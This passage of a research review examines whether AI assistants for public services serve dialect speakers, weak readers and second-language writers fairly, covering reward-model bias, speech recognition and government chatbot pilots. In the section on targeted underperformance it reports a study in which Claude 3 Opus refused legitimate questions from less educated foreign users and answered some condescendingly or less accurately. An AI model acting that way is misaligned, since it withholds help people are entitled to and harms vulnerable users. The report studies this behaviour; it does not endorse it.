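To study preference tuning, Yang gave ten reward models problems with their correct answers, changing only the dialect of each problem. Eight models showed a statistically significant difference in scores, with five favoring standard English and three favoring African American English. The direction also varied by task, with programming problems scoring higher in standard English, logic and planning problems scoring higher in African American English, and mathematics showing no clear difference. These task effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI favored opposite dialects, although one used the untuned version of a Llama model and the other used the tuned version.

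Yang concludes that the disadvantage accumulates at every stage. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that models acquire the gap in pretraining and keep it. Reward models would then have the gap too, because developers build them from pretrained models. Yang trained no models, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

### Why two studies of reward models disagree

Mire and colleagues found a much more consistent penalty for African American English. They tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and both answers into African American English, then counted how often each model still gave the better answer the higher score. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. Every model did worse, 12 of them by a statistically significant margin. All 17 also favored replies in standard English, even when the prompt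 was in African American English.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers translated. Yang translated only the questions, while Mire and colleagues also translated the answers, using rules that respell words by sound. In an answer about identity theft, "their name" became "dair name" and "birth" became "buth". One reward model then scored a refusal above this answer, which may reflect the odd spelling more than the dialect. In another example, a question about blood test results was identical in both versions, so only the translated answers could have changed the model's choice.

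The penalty was also far less consistent on human-written text. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 such pairs, mostly tweets and their standard English rewrites. Six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. This looks much more like Yang's result, though reward models don't usually score tweets without a prompt.

The two studies also measured different things. Preference tuning uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, but Yang's test compared the score of one answer across two prompts. These invented scores show how that can mislead:

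| Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dialect, scored by reward model A | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Dialect, scored by reward model B | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |

Yang's test would detect a dialect gap of 0.4 in model A, even though that model would train an assistant correctly. It would miss the problem with model B, which would train the assistant to give dialect speakers the worse answer. Mire and colleagues' test could detect that problem, but it can't easily distinguish a misjudged question from a badly translated answer. A better test for a public service would score two standard English answers to a question that a dialect speaker wrote.

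### What happened when researchers followed the training

Ryan, Held and Diyi Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested models before and after each stage of tuning. The models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

Before tuning, the models guessed correctly about 5% to 8% of the time, with a gap of roughly 1 percentage point between dialects. After tuning, the gap was up to 17.1 points. Most of this gap appeared when developers trained the models on example answers, the step before preference tuning. In one Mistral model, this step raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Preference tuning then changed much less, although in one case it significantly improved results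 for American English.

Tuning helped everyone, but it helped Americans most. The example answers may not have created the inequality. Pretraining may have left a gap that became visible only once the models could play the game, because a model that nearly always fails will fail about equally in every dialect. The study is also a limited test of human raters, since GPT-4 supplied the preference judgments for three of the four tuned models.

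In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) added dialect to the training of three small open models. They worked on Australian, Indian and Northern British English. A customer writing in Northern British English might say "Me parcel's not arrived; summat were up wi' the courier." They gave the models further pretraining on 18 varieties of English, trained them on example answers, and then compared three methods of preference tuning.

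Scores on dialect tests depended mainly on the first two steps of training. For instance, after training on example answers in Indian English, a Llama model judged the sentiment of a text correctly 81.5% of the time. After preference tuning, it was correct between 81.0% and 82.6% of the time, depending on the method.

Preference tuning had more effect on how the models wrote. Human judges, only two per dialect, compared models tuned for a single dialect with models tuned for all three together. Excluding ties, they judged the single-dialect version more dialectal in 71% of comparisons for Indian English and 85% for Northern British English, but only 34% for Australian English. The experiment rewarded models for writing in dialect, not for giving better answers to people who write in it, so it leaves open whether preference data designed to improve those answers would work.

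### What models associate with a dialect

A model can understand a question perfectly and still treat the person who asked it differently. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested for this by adapting a 1960 experiment in which people heard the same passage in two accents and judged the speakers. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, describe the method. A model reads a tweet in one dialect or the other, then predicts a word describing the person who wrote it. For a trait t, the association score is

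q(t) = average over all tweets of log(P(t after African American English) / P(t after standard English))

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after a tweet in African American English and 0.1% after its standard English version, that pair's score is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average across pairs means the model associates the trait more with African American English.

Hofmann and colleagues found that the preference-tuned models appeared to have the strongest covert biases, meaning biases that show up when a text contains dialect but doesn't mention race. Preference tuning may contribute to these biases, but they compared finished models, which differ in many other ways.

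Barnhart and colleagues therefore tuned Llama 3 8B themselves, using several methods. One version used 74,806 preference samples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had translated into African American English. None of this tuning changed the overall pattern of covert associations much. Before and after tuning, the model linked both very favorable and very unfavorable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. In a related test on unmatched tweets, nearly every model associated less prestigious jobs with African American English.

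This is reasonable evidence that translating ordinary preference data into a dialect isn't enough, but weaker evidence against preference data in general. The samples rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and nothing in them specifically rewarded equal treatment. Barnhart and colleagues also used a form of training that requires fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

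The associations persist in more recent work. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) covers ten models from several parts of the world. Nine of them associated African American English with negative traits when the writer was a prospective neighbor, and all ten did when the writer was a prospective roommate. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) found stronger bias when a model received both dialects together. That would matter more for an assistant that ranks applications than for one that answers a single resident.

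Developers can also change a model's behavior without new preference data. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that six open models tended to switch to standard English when continuing a text that began in African American English. Adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran was about twice as effective at keeping them in the original dialect as the best alternative, and the alternatives included fine-tuning. However, a model that stays in the dialect can still give incorrect answers.

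### When residents phone

Many people reach public services by phone, where an assistant may have to turn speech into text before it can answer. Accent then matters as well as grammar and vocabulary. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words missed + words added) / words actually spoken

If a caller says "I cannot pay my council tax" and the system transcribes it as "I can pay my council tax", the word error rate is 17% (one word in six), but the meaning is reversed.

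Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, cite a 2020 study of five commercial speech recognition systems that found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. In their own test of four commercial systems, the rates were 20% and 15%. The two tests aren't comparable, so the lower rates don't show that the systems improved. Scott and colleagues tested the 2022 versions of the systems, with only four speakers from each ethnic group reading words from a list. Because everyone read the same words, differences in vocabulary or grammar can't explain the gap they found.

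Newer systems haven't reliably solved the problem. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of second-language accents. In each set they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate, so their figures show the largest gap rather than the typical one. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount over time in only two sets.

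One of those two compared Irish English with Southern British English. The gap between them had generally shrunk since 2021, but it grew with each of the latest releases and returned to the five-year average of about 9 points for the newest system. Metzger and colleagues left out collections with too many noisy recordings, so results over a poor phone line could well be worse.

Outside English, some gaps are much larger. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares eleven dictation systems. Their error rates were below 5% on several European sets of recordings but between 49% and 62% on Emirati Arabic. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of those errors may be correct words that the reference transcript spells differently.

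More recordings can help a great deal. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, describes work by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois. OpenAI's Whisper Large had an error rate of 89%, while a smaller version of Whisper, after further training on Patois recordings, reached 30%. Madden and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

word error rate = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

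Here M is the model's size and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the data cuts errors by about 17%, and doubling the model's size cuts them by about 16%. At that rate, lowering the error rate from 30% to 15% with more data alone would take roughly 13 times as many recordings.

### How much new preference data could fix

Nobody has measured how much of the dialect gap preference data could close, but the evidence suggests it would close only a small part of the gap in accuracy. Models predicted African American English less well even before tuning. The gap between American, Indian and Nigerian English grew mostly during training on example answers. Preference tuning barely changed dialect test scores in the experiments by Painter and colleagues.

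Mire and colleagues found that reward models misjudged an average of 22% of pairs in standard English and 26% in African American English. New data that closed this gap would therefore remove roughly 4 of every 26 errors in African American English, or 15%. The true figure may be lower, since some of those errors probably came from the respelled answers. Reweighting existing judgments would be a poor way to close the gap, because Mire and colleagues found very little African American English in the public preference datasets they checked.

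Preference data contributes almost nothing to speech recognition, because choosing one answer over another gives the system no information about what the caller said. Transcribed recordings provide that information.

New preference data would be most useful for deciding how an assistant should write, because that is a question of taste that residents can answer for themselves. Painter and colleagues think people should at least have the option of a reply in their own dialect. But Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer who took reward models' bias toward standard English as proof that residents want replies in dialect could easily make the service worse.

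Improving accuracy probably needs a different kind of data. Dialect speakers could rewrite, in their dialect, questions whose correct answers the council already knows, and the developer could train the model to give the same correct answer to both versions. The reward would depend on whether the answer was correct, not on anyone's preference. The council could keep some of the pairs out of training to test whether the accuracy gap had closed.

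## Whether assistants work for people who read little or write in a second language

Dialect speakers may read standard English easily, but some residents can't get through a full page of it, and others read and write well in a language the council doesn't use. An assistant has to understand these residents' questions and give answers they can follow. Ratings don't reliably show whether it has done so, because people may like an answer they have misunderstood.

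### How many adults read little

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, tests the skills of people aged 16 to 65 about once a decade. In the 2023 round, an average of 26% scored in the lowest two of six literacy levels, from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile, according to the OECD's *Adult literacy skills*. On average, 17.1% were at Level 1 and 8.9% were below it, according to an OECD table reproduced by the Italian news site Greenreport. In England the figures were 11.5% and 6.0%. The shares among all adults are probably higher, because the survey excludes people over 65 and literacy tends to decline with age.

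The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* gives examples of what people do at each level. Tasks and people share one scale:

| Level | Scores | Example task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | Under 176 | Find how long a code is valid in a very short text message from a bank | 161 |
| Level 1 | 176–225 | Find one number in a short brochure about renting electric bicycles | 215 |
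| Level 2 | 226–275 | Find out how to order a recycling cart from a six-page community website | 270 |

A person has a 67% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals their score. Someone who scores 300 has a 28% chance of completing a task rated 350. If the chances fall at a similar rate lower on the scale, a person at the top of Level 1 has roughly a 30% chance of finding out how to order the recycling cart. An assistant could help that person a great deal by replacing six pages with two sentences. A long answer could make things worse, because texts at Level 1 typically have a few hundred words at most and little to distract the reader.

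An even larger group, adults at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy, typically struggles to fill out basic forms. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* puts this group at 31% of adults on average, 24% in England and 37% in the United States.

Some people who know little of the local language are well educated. The 2023 survey included a short interview in 43 languages for people who couldn't complete the main questionnaire because of a language barrier. They were 1.7% of respondents, and 91% of them were born abroad. The OECD estimated their scores from their backgrounds, and nearly all were at the bottom of the scale, but 31% of the group had some education beyond upper secondary school. A resident who writes halting English may therefore be a qualified engineer who needs a translation more than simpler text.

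Schooling is also an imperfect guide to reading ability. According to the OECD, 40% of adults with tertiary education read below Level 3. A developer who recruits raters by education will find some weak readers among graduates and some good ones among people without degrees.

Rating itself takes a fair amount of reading. The OECD describes comparing several pieces of information from dense or lengthy texts as a Level 3 skill, and about 57% of adults score below that level. Someone at Level 1 could say which of two short answers they prefer, but is unlikely to last long in a job comparing long ones. Weak readers therefore probably drop out of the work even when recruiters don't screen them out.

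### What models do when they know who is asking

A model might understand a question and still give a worse answer because of what it infers about the person asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested this at MIT with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography of the user in front. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, which covers science exams.

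One biography describes a Harvard-educated neuroscientist who plays the violin. Another describes Jimmy, from small-town Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'". A third describes Alexei, from a Russian village, who speaks English "but not fancy, yes?"

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude and Llama were all significantly less accurate when given a biography of a less educated user or a non-native speaker than when given no biography. On SciQ, the drop was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama and not statistically significant for GPT-4. Results were worst overall for users described as both less educated and non-native speakers.

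Those biographies differ in much more than schooling. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore wrote closely matched pairs, one American and one Iranian, in which only the education level changed and the hobbies and other details stayed the same. These are the shares of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly:

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
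| American, more educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this test. Claude 3 Opus's score fell by about 4 points for the less educated American and 26 for the less educated Iranian. Llama's fell by 21 points for the more educated American, more than for the less educated one, so much of its decline seems to come from having any biography in the prompt. The finding that all models serve less educated people worse is therefore weaker than it first looks, but the finding about Claude 3 Opus is very strong.

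Claude's refusals followed the same pattern. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% of questions with no biography. The rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for more educated foreigners, so neither trait had much effect alone. GPT-4 and Llama refused questions from less educated foreign users slightly less often than the same questions with no biography.

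When one user asked what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude declined to answer because the question had nothing to do with fishing, old cars or folk music, and suggested talking about those instead. It answered the same question correctly for other users. The researchers judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending, patronizing or mocking, compared with less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users.

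In some of these replies, Claude seems to have misunderstood the task and played the person described in the biography. One reply began with a stage direction about speaking in "simple, broken English" and went on to explain that people in "my village" don't worry about money matters. This is an easy mistake to make, because the prompt was a first-person introduction followed directly by an exam question, and it didn't specify that the introduction described the user. The role-playing probably inflated the refusal rate, but it doesn't explain the reply about ovulation, in which Claude spoke as itself.

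Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely introduce themselves this way, and that biographies written by a language model may be caricatures. But an assistant connected to a resident's account may automatically receive their country of birth, first language and benefit history, and ChatGPT's memory already carries details from one conversation to the next. A council could avoid much of this risk by giving the model only the details it needs to answer.

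### Whether newer models do the same

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their study in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, but it tested models from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the same biographies on newer ones. Related tests, also on older models, suggest that models can react to irrelevant personal details without consistently favoring the educated. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), which covers predictions of harmful drug reactions, ChatGPT-4o did worse when the prompt described a highly educated person. A medical version of Llama 3 was also less accurate for postgraduates than for people with less schooling or people in unstable housing.

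Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, came closer to what a public service would see, because they varied the wording of the question without describing the person asking. They collected Chinese requests for writing help from logs of real chatbot use. A model translated each request into English several times, with different levels of skill in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Another model scored the answers on a five-point scale, using a good translation of each request to judge the answer against what the person had meant.

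Each one-level improvement in the English, on a four-level scale, went with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better, depending on which aspect improved. A model ten times larger gave answers about 0.21 points better. If the effects add up evenly, going from the lowest level to the highest on the most influential aspect would go with an answer 0.42 points better, the same gain as from a model a hundred times larger.

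The content and mechanics of a request had the most influence on the quality of the answer. Grammar had less, and in a second comparison, which matched requests by meaning, requests with better grammar got slightly worse answers. A request with poor content gives the model less information about what the person wants, so part of the effect of content comes from missing information, which would handicap a human adviser too.

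The study shows that the problem didn't end with the models of 2024, but it has several weak points. A model produced the errors, and real learners may make different ones. Human reviewers gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so some versions changed the request slightly. The judging model's scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55). The study covers only open models, writing tasks and first replies, so a commercial assistant that asked a follow-up question might do better.

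### Whether preference training is to blame

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two ways preference training could have produced their results. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which would train a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. Training may also teach a model to withhold answers from people who seem likely to misunderstand them. Jad Kabbara, one of the researchers, makes the second point in MIT News' *Study*, noting that the model was clearly able to answer because it gave other users the answer.

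The experiment can't test either idea because it compares finished models, each shaped by pretraining, example answers, preference tuning and any other steps the developer took. Stereotypes about villagers are common in web text, so a model could have learned them before any rater saw its answers. All three developers used some form of preference tuning, but only Claude refused more questions from less educated foreigners than it did when given no biography, so preference tuning in general isn't enough to cause the extra refusals.

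A model could learn from preference data to mislead uneducated users in particular only if the prompts showed signs of low education and the people rating the answers shared those users' misconceptions. Paid raters usually judge answers to prompts that other people wrote, and most of InstructGPT's raters whose education is known were graduates. Their mistakes would lower accuracy for everyone. Learning to mislead uneducated users is more plausible with thumbs-up data from a product's users, because the person who writes the question also rates the answer.

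A proper test would give the same biographies to a single model before and after each stage of training, much as Ryan and colleagues did with dialects. If the less educated Iranian already got worse answers before preference tuning, new raters would be the wrong remedy. If the gap appeared only afterward, the developer could train two copies of the model on data that differed in one respect, such as whether raters had rewarded refusals, and see which copy showed the gap.

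### When an answer matches the question

Models also adapt to how people write. In its January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic estimated the years of schooling needed to understand the prompts and the answers in a million Claude.ai conversations. The averages for prompts and answers were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states. Anthropic concludes that Claude tends to give sophisticated answers only to sophisticated prompts.

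This is weaker evidence about individuals than the correlations suggest, because different topics need different language. Anthropic estimates about 13.8 years of schooling for both prompts and answers in software development, and between 9.1 and 9.4 years for everyday personal tasks. These differences could produce a correlation across countries even if Claude's answers didn't depend on how well each user writes. For example, if personal prompts require 9.1 years of schooling and answers to them 9.4, a country where 30% of conversations are about software and the rest are personal would average 10.5 years for prompts and 10.7 for answers. At 60% software, the averages would be 11.9 and 12.0. Countries with other mixes of these two topics would fall on the same straight line.

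Zhou and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that models match their answers to the user's writing, because it varied the English while keeping the intended request roughly the same. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but requests with less content, weaker organization or a more limited vocabulary got answers with the same weaknesses.

These kinds of matching affect weak readers differently. Simpler vocabulary probably helps. Worse organization hurts, because readers at Level 1 depend on clear cues to find the fact they need. Thinner content may do the most harm. If someone writes "permit run out what now", a good answer uses short words and still includes the fee, the deadline and what happens if they miss it. Leaving out the deadline would make the answer easier to read, but they could lose the permit as a result.

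Matching also assumes that people read about as well as they write. Many people read a second language much better than they write it, so an answer pitched at the level of their writing would tell them less than they could use. Matching also defeats the purpose of asking for help with a letter. A tenant who struggles with English wants a letter that a landlord will take seriously, and if the model imitates the tenant's vocabulary and organization, the letter will have the same weaknesses the tenant wanted help with.

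Writing at a chosen language level isn't trivial for current models. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models help with language teaching, reports that every model it covers, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, broke some basic requirements. These requirements include keeping to the right language level.

A developer can check for lost content separately from difficulty. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, built such a check at Google. One model rated how readable a simplified text was, from 1 to 10. Another listed the claims in the original, looked for each in the new version and added up penalties, such as 2 for a missing claim and 4 for a false addition. The system then searched for the instructions to the simplifying model that gave the highest value of

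readability − (sum of penalties)/10

On this scale, losing a whole claim lowers the score by 0.2 points, so a rewrite could drop four claims, gain one point of readability and still score higher overall. The researchers set the penalties by their own judgment and aimed to lose as little as possible, but a council would need to weigh claims against readability differently. It could make certain claims, such as deadlines, compulsory, so that no gain in readability could make up for omitting them.

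### Knowing what to tell the assistant

Models such as GPT-4o get nearly perfect scores on tests of medical knowledge, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, but their answers to the public still depend on what people tell them. A team led by the University of Oxford ran a randomized trial of medical advice that compared what language models can do on their own with what members of the public achieved by using them. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), the team drew up ten medical scenarios with doctors. People who asked an AI about their symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search.

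The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. According to a summary in Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the model sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back. The researchers also concluded that existing benchmarks and simulated conversations fail to predict the problems that arise with real users.

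An invented example shows how such losses build up. Suppose that 80% of people tell the model everything it needs, that the model then gives the right advice 95% of the time, and that 80% of those who get the right advice recognize it and act on it. Only 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8, or 61%, will do the right thing because of the model. The model would score 95% on a test that gave it complete descriptions. Even a model that was always right would raise the 61% only to 64%, unless it also helped people tell it what it needs or understand its advice.

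The trial is good evidence that asking an assistant for help takes skill, but it doesn't show how that skill varies with literacy. Its participants came from the general public, so weak readers may well do worse than they did. Thirty conversations are also too few to tell how much of the failure came from the questions and how much from the answers. The experience gap among Claude's users also suggests that asking takes skill, though the gap could have other explanations.

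Doctors ask questions because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and an assistant can do the same. For someone who finds writing hard, answering a few yes-or-no questions is much easier than composing a full account. Preference data may discourage assistants from asking, since Meta's thumbs-up predictor favored long answers over clarifying questions. A fairer test would start with the short, incomplete messages that people actually send and count how often the assistant asks for the missing fact.

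### Whether people understand plainer answers

There are few published measurements of how hard current chatbots' answers are to read. Anthropic's figures of roughly 9 to 14 years of schooling are among the few, and they are Claude's own estimates. The usual alternative is a readability formula, such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

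The Flesch-Kincaid formula puts text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word at grade 9.9, and text with 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word at grade 3.7. It uses only these two averages, so shuffling the words in each sentence doesn't change the grade, and neither does replacing a deadline with a wrong one of the same length. Guidroz and colleagues note that changes in the score correspond only loosely to how easy people find a text.

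Asking readers questions about what they have read is more reliable. Guidroz and colleagues randomly assigned 4,563 people to read difficult texts in their original form, in a version simplified by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, or in both. The 31 texts covered medicine, biology, law, finance, literature and technology. One medical text ended with "gas exchange is impaired", which the simplified version changed to "the lungs cannot exchange gases properly". The share of correct answers to a question about that text rose by 38 percentage points.

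Simplifying the text raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2% overall. The gain was 14.6 points for medical research, 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for legal texts such as housing documents, which are the closest to a council's work. When people could no longer see the text, they scored lower with both versions, but their scores were still about 4 points higher with the simplified one.

Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random, the share who knew it rose from about 30% to 35%, since (44.3 − 20)/80 = 0.30 and (48.2 − 20)/80 = 0.35. About two thirds of readers still hadn't understood the point being tested. Paid participants may have rushed, which would lower both figures, and someone with a real tax bill would presumably read more carefully.

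People also felt more confident and found the simplified texts easier, even on subjects where their understanding barely improved. The researchers warn that a rise in confidence is a poor proxy for a rise in comprehension. This is a problem for preference data, because a rater who finds an answer easy will probably prefer it, whether or not they have understood it.

*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2025) in which readers gave similar ratings to medical summaries written by language models and by people, but understood the human-written ones better. A developer who had only the ratings would have seen no reason to choose the human-written summaries.

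Chan and colleagues then tested personalized summaries. Fifty people without medical training each read expert summaries of three studies. For three other studies, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a personalized summary. Participants answered more comprehension questions correctly after reading the personalized summaries and rated them more highly.

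The wording may explain only part of the benefit. People had discussed each study with the chatbot before they read its summary, so they had spent longer on the subject and had heard some of it before. The personalized summaries also always came second. Of the 83 people who finished the first stage, 33 dropped out before the end, and they may have been the ones who found the reading hardest. In separate tests of several models, Chan and colleagues found that personalization could add false statements and reinforce readers' existing biases.

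Neither trial included many people who read little or write in a second language. Guidroz and colleagues accepted only native English speakers or people who used English as their main language, and at most 3% of their participants had left school without a high school diploma. Everyone in Chan and colleagues' study was fluent in English and answered a question about health statistics correctly. Earlier trials recruited people who have trouble reading, but they were tiny. One had 18 people with intellectual disabilities, and another had 23 people with dyslexia.

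A council could run a larger trial itself, and the size it needs depends heavily on how much difference it expects plainer answers to make. Suppose it gives half of a group of residents the usual answer and half a plainer one, then asks each person one question about it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people it needs in each half is about

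n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who answer correctly in each half. Detecting a rise from 44.3% to 48.2% would take about 2,560 people in each half. A rise of 14.6 points, like the one for medical texts, would take about 180. Plainer answers helped most in Google's trial on the questions that people had found hardest. If they help weak readers as much, a few hundred adults recruited through literacy classes and English courses would be enough to show it.

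## What trials of government and utility assistants have measured

Exam problems and paid readers can reveal a model's weaknesses, but they can't show how well a public service works for the people who need it. A few governments have now tested assistants on their own users. GOV.UK Chat, the subject of one of the fullest published accounts, scored well for accuracy in its pilots. But the participants had chosen to try a new AI tool, and the satisfaction figures seem to come from only 45 survey responses.

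### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, built Chat to look up official guidance before it answers. *DSIT*, a GDS transparency record from October 2025, describes the process. GDS removed documents likely to contain personal data, then split the remaining 100,000 or so pages into about 700,000 passages. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning. Anthropic's Claude writes an answer from them, and a language model then checks the answer and blocks it if the tone or quality isn't good enough. The user also gets links to the source pages.

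GDS doesn't train the model. The October 2025 version of the assistant used Claude Sonnet 4 as Anthropic supplied it, so the tone and length of its answers and its readiness to refuse came partly from Anthropic's tuning and partly from GDS's written instructions. Those instructions tell the model to ignore its training data and rely on GOV.UK pages. That makes sense for facts, but it may do little to change the style the model learned from other people's preferences. The record has no information about whose preferences those were.

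### The two pilots

After a small test with hundreds of invited users in late 2023, GDS ran two larger pilots. It describes the first in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) and summarizes both in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| Where people found it | Links on selected business pages | A test version of the GOV.UK app for iPhones |
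| Model | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Questions per user | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Survey responses analyzed | 576 | 45 |

Besides counting questions, GDS tested the assistant with users and assessed its answers in both pilots. In the web pilot, it gave 99 people five timed tasks each, asked 15 people to keep diaries for a week, and scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In the app pilot, it reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that Chat was meant to handle, tested four answer speeds with 144 people, and watched 12 people use the assistant.

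According to the transparency record, early results showed that people found GOV.UK Chat faster and easier than browsing the site, and comparable to using its search box. The Oxford-led medical trial also found that AI did no better than an ordinary internet search, though that trial measured people's decisions, while GDS mostly measured how easily people found information.

### How accurate the answers were

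Accuracy rose from 76% in GDS's earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content. Many of the answers that failed dealt with only part of the question. GDS used subject experts and automated tools to judge the answers, and some of those tools are language models.

Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers it gave, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), and the other 21% got an inaccurate one or none. A person who gets no answer still has to find help elsewhere, though that is often better than getting a wrong answer.

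This improvement is encouraging for the view that one tuning can serve everyone. GDS achieved it by changing models, improving the search for relevant passages and rewriting the model's instructions, without training a model on anyone's ratings. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed. The experts also judged answers against official guidance, which doesn't change with the age or schooling of the person asking.

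But an accuracy score depends on which questions people ask and how they word them. As an invented example, suppose Chat is right 92% of the time on questions like the pilot users' and 75% of the time on questions like everyone else's. If 90% of the test questions are of the first kind, it scores 90.3%. If the public's questions are evenly split between the two kinds, the same assistant scores 83.5%.

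In the web pilot, some people phrased questions in ways that Chat couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. GDS responded by letting Chat ask a clarifying question when a user's question is ambiguous. Meta's thumbs-up predictor undervalued clarifying questions, so GDS probably did better by reading failed conversations than it would have by following ratings.

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS's account of the engineering, lists six criteria for evaluating answers. They cover whether an answer:

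- stays within the retrieved guidance
- is relevant
- is factually accurate
- is complete
- is reliable
- avoids embarrassing or harmful content

A reader could misunderstand an answer that passes all six.

### What 45 survey responses can show

GDS reports that 73% of the app users it surveyed found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. It doesn't state the number of responses beside these percentages, but they almost certainly come from a survey with 45 responses, the only one on usefulness and satisfaction in its list of methods for the app pilot. 33 out of 45 is 73.3%, and 29 out of 45 is 64.4%.

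The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n people is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a sample of 45, the 73.3% who found Chat useful has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, giving a range of 60% to 86%. The margin for satisfaction is 14 points, giving a range of 50% to 78%. With the web pilot's 576 responses, the margin for the same 73% would have been less than 4 points, but GDS's summary has no satisfaction figure from that survey.

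Even a 13-point margin of error is too small, because the formula assumes that the respondents were a random sample of the pilot's users. At most 7% of the 641 users responded, and they may have been the ones with the strongest opinions. If none of the other 596 found Chat useful, the true share would be 5%, and if all of them did, it would be 98%. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey alone can't show where the true share falls between them.

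Approval also seems to have changed little during the project. In the late 2023 test, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Accuracy improved considerably from GDS's first benchmark to its latest, so one might have expected a clearer rise in satisfaction. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate rise, and slow answers may have offset some of the benefit of better accuracy. Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to respond, and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster answers.

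GDS nevertheless kept the slower models because it considers accuracy most important. A company competing for subscribers might have chosen differently. This is a small example of a public body putting correct answers ahead of answers that people rate more highly.

### Who was missing

The web pilot was for people who rely on GOV.UK to run a business. Someone checking their disability benefit would have had little reason to visit the pages that linked to it, and people who always phone would never have seen the link. GDS also used a waiting list, which favors people willing to come back later.

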